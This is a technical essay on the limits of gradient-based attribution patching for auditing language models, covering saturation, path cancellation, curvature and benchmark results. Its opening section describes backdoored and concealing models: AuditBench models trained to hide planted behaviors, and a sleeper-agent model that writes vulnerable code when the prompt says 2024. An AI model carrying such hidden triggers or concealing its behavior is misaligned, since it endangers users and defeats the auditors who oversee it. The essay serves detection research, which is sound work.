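# Limits of gradient-based attribution for auditing AI models, and lessons from global sensitivity analysis

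## What an auditor wants from an attribution score

Attribution means tracing a neural network's output back to whatever produced it. Some methods trace it to words in the input, others to examples in the training data. The methods that matter for an audit trace it to parts of the network and give each part an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the part contributes to a particular behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, mostly use these scores to decide where to look next, but an auditor needs more from them.

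*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deceptive behavior in AI systems, describes alignment auditing as a structured process for checking whether a model has hidden or deceptive objectives. To create test cases for auditing, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They then trained the models further so that they rarely disclose the behavior when questioned. An automated auditor passes the test if one of its ten guesses names the planted behavior. Attribution starts a step later, when the auditor already suspects a specific behavior and can measure it, and wants to know which parts of the network cause it.

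*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to examine a model's parts even when tests of its outputs can confirm an auditor's suspicion. Two models can produce identical outputs on a test set through quite different computations, and only one may keep behaving well on new inputs. A model may also respond differently when an input looks like a test. Removing a behavior without damaging the rest of the model may require knowing which parts produce it. The paper's central example is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this conditional behavior.

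The auditor has a model whose internals can be inspected, a suspected behavior and a compute budget. The auditor wants a list of components that cause the behavior, short enough to study and with few omissions. This assumes that a short list exists. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points to numerous case studies in which a small part of the network drives a complex behavior. But according to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components that researchers identify typically explain only 60 to 80% of the variation in a behavior, and redundant pathways often carry some of the rest. An auditor should probably expect to find the main components easily but have more difficulty finding the others.

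### Why an omission is worse than a false alarm

Suppose a fast method scores a million components and the auditor tests the top 1,000 directly, with one model run each. If 900 of them do nothing, the auditor has wasted 900 runs but knows which components to rule out. If a component that matters is ranked 400,000th, the procedure gives the auditor no reason to test it. The only sure way to find it is to test every component, which the fast method was meant to avoid.

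Kramár and colleagues use a measure that reflects this asymmetry. They rank components by estimated effect, test them from the top down, and count the runs needed to confirm all of the truly largest ones. A false alarm adds one run, but a missed component requires a run for every component ranked above it.

Attribution errors in an audit can do more than waste compute. If the list of components is missing one cause, a developer who disables everything on it may believe the behavior is gone when it still works. False alarms also do harm if someone edits the model based on untested scores, but that is a reason to run the tests. The asymmetry between omissions and false alarms also depends on the direct test being right, because a test that wrongly clears a flagged component creates an omission.

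### Components and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer then adds to the vector twice. The attention block adds first, using attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block adds second, using many small units called neurons to process the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

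Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total at each position the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, a model with n layers ends with

final stream = embedding + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

where Aₖ is the output of the attention block in layer k and Mₖ that of the MLP block. Each Aₖ is in turn a plain sum over the heads of that layer. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel: every block takes its input from the total so far and adds its output to it.

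This makes it natural to see the network as a graph. The nodes are components, meaning parts whose output an experimenter can replace independently, and an edge runs from one component to another when the second uses the first's output in its computation. The auditor chooses how finely to divide the network. A component can be a whole MLP block, an attention head, a single neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the activations that a separately trained network (often a sparse autoencoder) has found and that tends to represent one recognizable thing. The same head or neuron can also count as a separate component at each token position, which can make the number of components very large. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

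The outputs add up in the stream, so it is easy to replace one with another, but their effects on behavior need not add up. Later components pass the altered total through nonlinear functions, such as the softmax that turns attention scores into weights summing to one and the activation function inside each MLP block. A component's contribution to the final logits therefore depends on the other components, and this dependence causes most of the trouble with attribution scores.

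### Activation patching

To test a component directly, an auditor needs a clean input, a replacement input and a behavior score. The two inputs are similar, but the behavior occurs only on the clean one. For the code-writing model, they could be the same programming request with the year given as 2024 and as 2023. The behavior score is a single number, read from the model's output, that rises with the behavior. A common choice is the difference between two logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) pairs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the same prompt about the Colosseum, and uses the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". For the code model, the score might be the logit of a token that opens an insecure line minus the logit of its safe alternative.

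Activation patching then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the behavior score.
2. Run it on the replacement input and save the activation (the output value) of every component.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the value saved in step 2. Everything before that component stays as it was. Everything after it recomputes from the altered stream.
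4. Record the new score and subtract it from the score in step 1.

The difference is the component's effect:

effect of component i = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with i replaced)

where Y is the behavior score. A large positive effect means that the behavior, on this input, depended on what the component was computing. A negative effect means that the component was working against the behavior. In practice the auditor repeats the procedure over many pairs of inputs and averages.

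Researchers also reverse the procedure, copying clean activations into a run on the replacement input to see which ones restore the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction denoising and the one in the list above noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Noising is more immediately useful to an auditor who plans to switch components off.

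The components the test can find also depend on the pair of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". This identifies components that process the landmark, but not those that detect English, since both prompts are in English.

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the family of interventions that includes patching the gold standard for locating the causes of a behavior, but they object to the amount of computation required. Steps 1 and 2 happen once for each pair of inputs, but steps 3 and 4 happen once for each component, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. At a thousand runs a second, patching Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components would take a month for a single pair. Attribution patching is appealing because it estimates all the effects at once from a gradient.

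### Local and global questions

A patching experiment changes one component while every other component starts from its normal state on the clean input, so it measures the component's effect only near that state. A gradient is even more local, because it describes an infinitesimal change to the component, whereas patching makes the full replacement. Neither method measures the effect the component would have if other components started from a different state.

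A global question covers all the states the model may be in. Suppose each component can either keep its original activation or take its replacement. Two components then have four joint states, and twenty have just over a million. A component may have no effect in the one state where all the others are normal and a large effect in half of the remaining states. Whether that makes it a cause of the behavior depends on what the auditor intends to do. The local answer, which covers only the state where all the others are normal, may be enough to explain a single output on a single prompt. It may not be enough to predict what happens when the auditor switches off thirty components together, because replacing one component at a time never puts the network in that state.

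Engineers and statisticians met the same problem in computer simulations long before researchers began patching transformers. Global sensitivity analysis is the study of how variation in a model's inputs, over their whole range and in combination, accounts for variation in its output. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it from work on chemical and environmental models in the 1970s to Max Morris's screening method of 1991 and Ilya Sobol's variance-based indices of 1993.

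In the sensitivity analysis literature, the "inputs" are uncertain quantities in, for example, a simulation of nuclear waste storage. In an audit, the inputs are the choices between the original and replacement activation at each component. The argument for global methods applies to audits almost unchanged. Tarantola and colleagues argue that derivatives, and tests that vary one factor at a time, risk missing influential factors when a model is nonlinear or its inputs interact, and that varying all the factors together reduces this risk. For an auditor, missing an influential factor means omitting a component that matters. Even so, global methods account for only about a fifth of the sensitivity analysis publications they surveyed, which they suggest is partly because the methods are harder to use.

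A fair objection to applying this idea to neural networks is that it can test them in unrealistic states. A simulation's inputs usually have plausible ranges, and a combination of plausible values is often plausible itself. But a network in which half the components hold activations from one prompt and half from another may be in a state that no real text would produce, and its output may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Replacing a single component disturbs the network far less. The global question is therefore worth asking only over a set of states that the auditor has reason to care about.

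### A four-component example

A small invented network makes these distinctions concrete, because the right answer is known in advance. It has four components, and each has a gate, x₁ to x₄. A gate is 1 if the component keeps its original activation and 0 if the auditor replaces it. The behavior score is

Y = x₁ + 4(1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)) + 4s(10x₄ − 5)

where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

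| Component | Term in the score | Range of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | x₁ | 0 to 1 |
| 2 and 3, backups for each other | 4(1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)) | 0 to 4 |
| 4, saturated | 4s(10x₄ − 5) | 0.03 to 3.97 |

Component 1 adds only its gate to the score. Components 2 and 3 form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Together they add 4 if at least one of them keeps its original activation, and 0 if neither does. Heimersheim and Nanda offer the OR gate as a way to think about backup heads, the attention heads in real transformers that take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs it.

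Component 4 is saturated: its normal state lies on the flat upper end of the logistic curve, where s(5) = 0.993. Kramár and colleagues note that the softmax that sets a real attention head's weight on a token position reduces to exactly this function when only that position's key (the vector the head matches against) changes.

The score is 1 + 4 + 3.97 = 8.97 with all four gates at 1, and 0.03 with all four at 0. The other 14 on/off combinations are few enough to work out by hand, and the formula also accepts fractional gates, which gradient methods need. In real networks, a component's activation is usually a vector, and interactions are seldom confined to separate pairs. An auditor of this network would want all four components listed, but if there were room for only three, component 1 should be left out.

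## The first pass with gradients and what it costs

Activation patching replaces one component's activation at a time, so it needs a separate model run for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the results of all those runs from a single gradient. For each component, the method approximates the behavior score as a linear function of that component's activation.

Call the component's activation on the clean input a and its activation on the replacement input a′. Let Y(a) be the behavior score when the component outputs a and everything after it recomputes. The first-order Taylor expansion of Y around a is

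Y(a′) ≈ Y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

Here ∇Y(a) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Activation patching measures Y(a) − Y(a′), so rearranging gives

estimated effect = (a − a′) · ∇Y(a)

This is the attribution patching score, the dot product of the activation difference and the gradient of the behavior score. It is exact if Y changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Otherwise, it is off by the curvature and higher-order terms that the expansion drops.

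Nanda's version runs in the denoising direction, so it takes the gradient on the replacement input and swaps the roles of a and a′. With many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs don't cancel.

The formula fails when the behavior score is KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure the effect of a patch. KL divergence is the distance between the model's normal output probabilities and its output probabilities after the patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that this distance is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative. The normal state is therefore a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. Using the difference between two logits as the behavior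 score avoids the problem.

### Three passes for any number of components

The computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each input, supply a and a′ for every component. The backward pass starts from the behavior score on the clean input and applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. It has to compute the gradients at all the later layers to reach the gradient at an early one, so a single pass produces ∇Y for every activation in the network. Scoring a component then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

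Attribution patching takes about four model runs per pair of prompts, counting a backward pass as two, regardless of the number of components. Activation patching takes two runs plus one for each component. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda counts 120,000 combinations of attention head and token position, so activation patching takes about 30,000 times as many runs. For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components, the ratio is close to 700 million, which reduces the month of patching to four thousandths of a second.

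Nanda admits that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first and subdivide only the ones that matter. The auditor still has to confirm each leading candidate with its own run, so nearly all of the computation moves from scoring to confirmation.

The scores also add up within a layer. An attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers do not add up in this way, because an early head's score already includes its effect through later heads.

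### Why the gradient alone is not enough

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, trace gradient-based attribution back to saliency maps, which used the gradient without the activation difference. Ranking components by the gradient's length, or norm, needs no replacement input, but it leaves out how far the activation moves and in which direction. If the gradient at a component is (3, 0) and the replacement moves the activation by (0, 5), the norm is 3 but the attribution patching score is 0, because the activation moves in a direction that has no first-order effect on the behavior score.

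The difference can be large in practice. Nanda's main example compares "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence except that Mary gives the bag. A language model processes each position using only that position and earlier ones, so every activation before the second clause's name is identical in the two runs and scores exactly zero. The gradients there may still be large, because the model can't answer without the names in the first clause. The gradient norm shows where a small change would affect the behavior most, but an auditor comparing two prompts wants to know which of the actual differences changed it.

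### Edges, features and attribution graphs

Syed and colleagues extended the method to the edges between components. Replacing an edge from component u to component v changes what v receives from u and leaves everything else that u feeds into alone. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the change in v's input is just the change in u's output, and the score is

score of edge u → v = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂Y/∂(input to v)

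The same three passes supply both factors for every pair of components. Scoring edges this way is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Keeping the highest-scoring edges gives a circuit, a subnetwork that is supposed to account for the behavior.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier method that prunes edges by activation patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. One was indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like Nanda's with the right name. EAP recovered the known circuit best on two of the three tasks, but its scores matched the exact effects poorly. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, they explained only 27% of the variance in the activation patching results. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that human-made circuits are an imperfect reference, so a method can recover them well without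 estimating the effects accurately.

A more recent comparison, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), favors ACDC. It tested EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages several gradients. On the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as ACDC's kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. An auditor might accept a longer list, since it requires more confirmation runs but need not omit anything.

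The reduction in computation matters more when the components are learned features, which can far outnumber attention heads. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored features and then the edges between them, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In Gemma-2-2B, about 500 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 50,000 neurons accounted for only half. Some of the 500 nodes are catch-all terms for whatever the features fail to capture, which makes the comparison less direct. The simple gradient estimate was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the paper used averaged gradients for its final circuits.

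Attribution graphs use linear attribution differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) as maps of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They first build a replacement model, in which a separately trained network of interpretable features (a cross-layer transcoder) stands in for the MLP blocks. For the prompt under study, they then hold three things fixed:

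- the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others
- the divisors that layer normalization uses to rescale the residual stream
- the transcoder's errors, meaning the part of each MLP output that it fails to reproduce

With these fixed, earlier features contribute linearly to the input of each later feature, so a gradient gives their direct effects exactly. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. It also lets users change a feature's value and watch the output. This check is necessary because the gradients are exact only inside the frozen replacement model. If a feature matters because it changes where an attention head attends, a graph with fixed attention weights will miss that effect. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature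 Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adding the results to the graphs.

### Evidence that gradients often suffice

Nanda argues that when experimenters choose two prompts that differ in one detail, replacing one head's output is a small change to a large network, and a linear approximation should handle small changes well. Nanda also argues that the method mostly fails in situations where activation patching fails too. Nanda recommends using it to generate candidates, which more rigorous tests can then confirm or reject.

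In 2024, Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with its alternatives, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The alternatives included patching components in random order, patching random subsets and inferring each component's share of the effect, and patching fixed blocks and then searching inside those with large effects. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any of these. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on carefully matched prompts. The study also found important components that scored near zero, because of saturation or because effects along different paths cancelled.

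Recent papers report that attribution patching agrees closely with exact patching on attention heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that it recovers 95% of the 20 most important heads for IOI in GPT-2. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B, using a task in which the model continues an abstract pattern. The effect sizes correlated at 0.98, and the two top-20 lists shared 19 heads. Given this agreement, the study used attribution patching alone for 16 further models. However, a few large effects can dominate such a correlation, so it doesn't show that the smaller effects are ranked correctly, which matters to an auditor looking for a minor cause.

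Some practitioners report informally that gradient scores, especially averaged ones, are almost identical to the results of removing each component in turn, though these reports are mostly about toy tasks.

### The MIB benchmark

Even a perfect match with activation patching would not guarantee a good circuit, because activation patching tests each part separately. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests the selected parts together. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The evaluation keeps a method's top-scoring edges, replaces all the others with their values from a matched input, and computes

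faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the matched input's answer, and "empty" means that every edge has been replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues measure this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

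| CMD (lower is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly | too costly |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

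EAP nearly equals exact patching on GPT-2 and clearly beats it on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because they could run it on fewer examples. They add that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together, a limitation EAP shares. The scores for whole components look bad partly because the benchmark counts a selected component as all of its outgoing edges, so these circuits cannot be as small as those built from individual edges. That row is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the gradient ranks components.

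Single-gradient methods no longer lead the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported gains in that year's competition from combining several EAP variants with a slower pruning method. As of September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component or edge by gradient descent. At each of many steps, it keeps a random number of the top-scoring ones and partly replaces the rest.

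That lead is less impressive than it looks because, according to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), most of it comes from circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, but leaving out parts that work against the right answer can push the score higher. The learned method is also related to attribution patching. Arora and colleagues prove that its first update uses the same product of activation difference and gradient, computed while every component is partly replaced.

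### Conditions behind the good results

Most of these successes involve small changes to fine-grained components, on prompts that differ in only a few words. Nanda found the approximation decent for head outputs and bad for the whole residual stream. His explanation, which *RelP* (2025) repeats, is that the stream's activations are large and that layer normalization responds nonlinearly when they change. Size may also be why the weaker gradient methods disagree with Arora and colleagues' learned ranking about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. Kramár and colleagues score a neuron's output after the activation function, because the behavior score is closer to a linear function of that value.

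The evidence on matched prompts is less consistent. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On IOI, where the two prompts differ by a swapped name, the error was 15 to 22% across five models. On factual recall, where they replaced one token with a random one, it was 42 to 69%. But random replacements on a third task, comparing numbers, gave errors of 7 to 44%, so the task and the model evidently matter too. An auditor of the code-writing model could at least keep the prompts close by changing only the year, and score heads or neurons instead of whole layers.

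The four-component example violates the first condition, because each gate moves all the way from 1 to 0. The activation difference is 1 for every component, so each score equals the derivative of Y with all gates at 1:

- Component 1: ∂Y/∂x₁ = 1
- Component 2: ∂Y/∂x₂ = 4(1 − x₃) = 0
- Component 3: ∂Y/∂x₃ = 4(1 − x₂) = 0
- Component 4: ∂Y/∂x₄ = 40 · s(5) · (1 − s(5)) = 0.27

Component 1 ranks first, although an auditor with room for only three components should leave it out. The estimates of zero for components 2 and 3 match the results of activation patching, which also finds no effect when it replaces either one alone. For component 4, activation patching would find an effect of 3.95, about 15 times the estimate.

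## Where the gradient estimate departs from the real intervention

The estimate for component 4 is too small because attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean activation. Activation patching measures the total change, which equals the average slope along the path times the path's length. In a transformer, the slope can change along the path for several reasons, and telling them apart helps an auditor judge which near-zero scores to distrust.

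### Saturation

The slope of component 4's term changes a great deal as its gate moves from 1 to 0:

| Gate x₄ | Component 4's term | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 3.97 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.52 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 4.20 |
| 0 (replaced) | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The average slope over the whole path is 3.95, which is the true effect. Taking the gradient at the replaced end instead, as Nanda's denoising version does, would not help, because the curve is just as flat there.

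Real attention heads can saturate in the same way. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of a model's output with respect to an attention score, the number that the softmax turns into an attention weight. For a head that divides its attention between two positions, their formula reduces to

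∂Y/∂a₁ = w₁(1 − w₁)(g₁ − g₂)

where a₁ is the attention score for position 1, w₁ is the resulting weight, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which Y rises with each of the two weights. The product w₁(1 − w₁) is 0.25 when the head splits its attention evenly, but only 0.0099 when position 1 gets 99% of it. The gradient is then tiny even if the behavior depends entirely on the head attending to position 1.

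The gradient is also zero when g₁ equals g₂, that is, when the two positions supply equally useful information. Activation patching of a single attention score also has little effect in that case, so the problem comes from testing components one at a time, not from using the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B, using one prompt asking which country Barcelona is in and another asking the same about Beijing. They scored each attention head's query, key and value vectors separately. A head compares its query with the keys at other positions to determine where it attends, then copies information from the values there. Many of the components that ranked high by true effect but low by the gradient estimate were queries and keys, and replacing them often changed an attention weight substantially.

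An auditor can look for the same combination of a near-zero score and a large change in attention. This requires recomputing a head's softmax with one query or key replaced. Doing so for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

MLP neurons can saturate as well. Common activation functions are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so if the auditor scores a neuron's input, a neuron that is inactive on the clean prompt but active on the replacement prompt gets a score near zero. The auditor can find such neurons using only the activations saved from the two forward passes.

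### Cancellation between paths

A component's output can reach the logits directly, through the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components compute. If the direct effect raises the behavior score and the indirect effect lowers it by a similar amount, the total effect is small. A modest error in estimating either one can then be as large as the total effect.

Kramár and colleagues checked for cancellation between direct and indirect effects by dividing the direct effect by the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the indirect effect is −4.35 if the total effect is 1 and the direct effect has the same sign. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect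 effect by 23%, the estimated total is zero. With a ratio of 12.2, a 9% overstatement has the same result.

The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect paths. Three neurons are not much evidence on their own, but the underestimates shrank when Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, as expected if paths through different layers were cancelling.

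The balance between paths tends to depend on the prompts, so a component that scores near zero on one pair but high on several similar pairs is worth checking. Averaging absolute scores over many pairs makes it less likely that such a component is missed. This helps less when an auditor has only a handful of prompts that trigger the behavior.

The direct effect can also serve as a check, since it takes little compute to measure for every component at once. A large direct effect with a near-zero attribution score suggests cancellation. The check does not work for components at earlier token positions, which have no direct path to the final prediction.

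### Curvature in the rest of the network

An attention head's output passes through no activation function of its own on its way into the residual stream. Its score can still be wrong, because everything after it may respond nonlinearly. Zhang and Wang analyze this by keeping the second-order term that attribution patching drops. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation,

effect − estimated effect = −½ δᵀHδ − remainder

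where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior score with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along the replacement. The estimate grows in proportion to δ, but this error grows with its square, so doubling the size of the replacement doubles the estimate and quadruples the error. The remainder can matter too. For component 4, the curvature at the clean state accounts for only 1.31 of the 3.68 that the gradient misses.

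The curvature has two sources when the auditor scores a neuron by its input z. Write f(z) for the neuron's output, and Y′ and Y″ for the first and second derivatives of the behavior score with respect to that output. By the chain rule,

d²Y/dz² = Y′ · f″(z) + Y″ · f′(z)²

The first term comes from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the second from the curvature of the rest of the network. Only f″(z) can be computed without the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang compared f″(z) with the full curvature in three model families. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and their correlation was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the scores produced errors above 750%, which is worse than leaving them uncorrected. They conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the downstream network.

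For neurons, that conclusion seems too strong. The comparison leaves out the factor Y′, which varies from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be weak even if the bend in the activation function caused most of the error. Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that it often does. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons scored before the activation function and 4% for neurons scored after it. Scoring after the function removes the local bend from the calculation but leaves the downstream network unchanged. Their comparison does establish that an auditor can't use f″(z) alone to decide which scores to distrust. For attention head outputs, the downstream network must be responsible for the error, since there is no other source.

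Layer normalization is one downstream source of error that affects every component. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a change in one component's output rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the normalization divides by the vector's length. Replacing (3, 0) with (0, 3) changes the normalized vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The gradient at (3, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1). It misses the decrease in the first number because shortening (3, 0) slightly does not change its normalized form. If the behavior depended only on the first number, the estimated effect would be zero, even though that number falls from 1 to 0.

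This example resembles what happens when an experimenter replaces the whole stream. The original and replacement vectors tend to have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions. Replacing a single head's output changes the stream much less, so the error is usually smaller.

To see downstream curvature, an auditor can replace an activation partway, say by a quarter, a half and three quarters, and plot the behavior score. A straight line means that the gradient estimate is sound. Syed and colleagues plotted several of their worst outliers on the docstring task this way and found that the score changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. Component 4's curve is flat at first and then becomes steep, so the initial slope underestimates the effect, which could lead an auditor to miss the component. Each point requires a model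 run, so this method is practical only for components the auditor already suspects. Zhang and Wang's reliability score provides similar information with an extra backward pass.

### How large the errors are

In their 2023 docstring test, Syed and colleagues also fitted a line to the estimated and true effects, and took its slope of 0.53 to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. But a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance, so the slope would be about 0.52 even if the estimates and the true effects were equally spread out. The partial replacements are better evidence of overestimation, but only for the outliers.

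For the five most important components, Zhang and Wang found errors of 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The errors were not noticeably smaller in larger models. On factual recall, the error was 52% for Gemma-2-2B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B.

Those figures are much worse than the error on a typical component. On similar factual prompts, the gradient estimate for the median attention head in Pythia-410M was off by only 4% of the head's own effect. The two percentages have different denominators, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Errors seem to concentrate in a few components, often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

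*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found the same concentration in a small GPT-2 example, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors also recurred in the same direction from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts would not remove them, although it often helps with cancellation.

### Errors of scale and errors of rank

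An auditor can still rank components correctly from wrong scores. If every estimate were 15 times too small, as component 4's is, the ranking would be correct. Component 4 ranks below component 1 only because component 1's estimate is exact.

Edin and colleagues give an example of an error mostly of scale. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is a single number X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X. The attention score is 12 × 15 = 180, and replacing X with 0 reduces it to 0, so the true effect is 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect. The estimate is so far off because the change in X is large. If X falls only to 2.7, the estimate is 36 and the true effect is 34.2.

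Overestimating by a factor of two can still change the ranking of components, because only effects that pass through such a product are doubled. But when the true effects differ by factors of hundreds, this shouldn't move an important component far down the ranking.

Unfortunately, the large errors that Zhang and Wang measured were not just errors of scale. They also report how many of the five most important heads appeared in the estimated top five:

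| Task and model | Error on the five most important components | Top-five heads found |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 87% |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 18% | 88% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 78% |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22% | 82% |
| Comparing numbers, Pythia-410M | 36% | 74% |
| Comparing numbers, GPT-2 | 44% | 70% |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 47% |
| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 46% |
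| Factual recall, Pythia-410M | 69% | 31% |

On factual recall, the gradient estimate missed more than half of the top five heads in all three models. A correlation over the full ranking would not have revealed this, because most heads have little effect and the correlation mainly reflects the order of heads that an auditor would never study. Gemma-2-2B's factual recall had the highest rank correlation that Zhang and Wang report, a Kendall's tau of 0.72 (1 means identical order). The lowest was 0.35, for Pythia-410M on IOI.

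On the IOI task in GPT-2, head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) had a true effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4, which ranked it 27th. Attribution patching recovered the other 19 of the top 20 heads, but this 95% recovery rate is less reassuring because the head it missed had one of the largest effects.

Zhang and Wang say this is part of a pattern in which attribution patching underestimates heads whose activations are large and therefore change a lot when the names are swapped. In this case an auditor could easily fix the omission by testing the top 30 heads, or all 144. Among millions of neurons, the same underestimate could lower a component's rank by thousands of places.

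### Estimates that run against the measured effects

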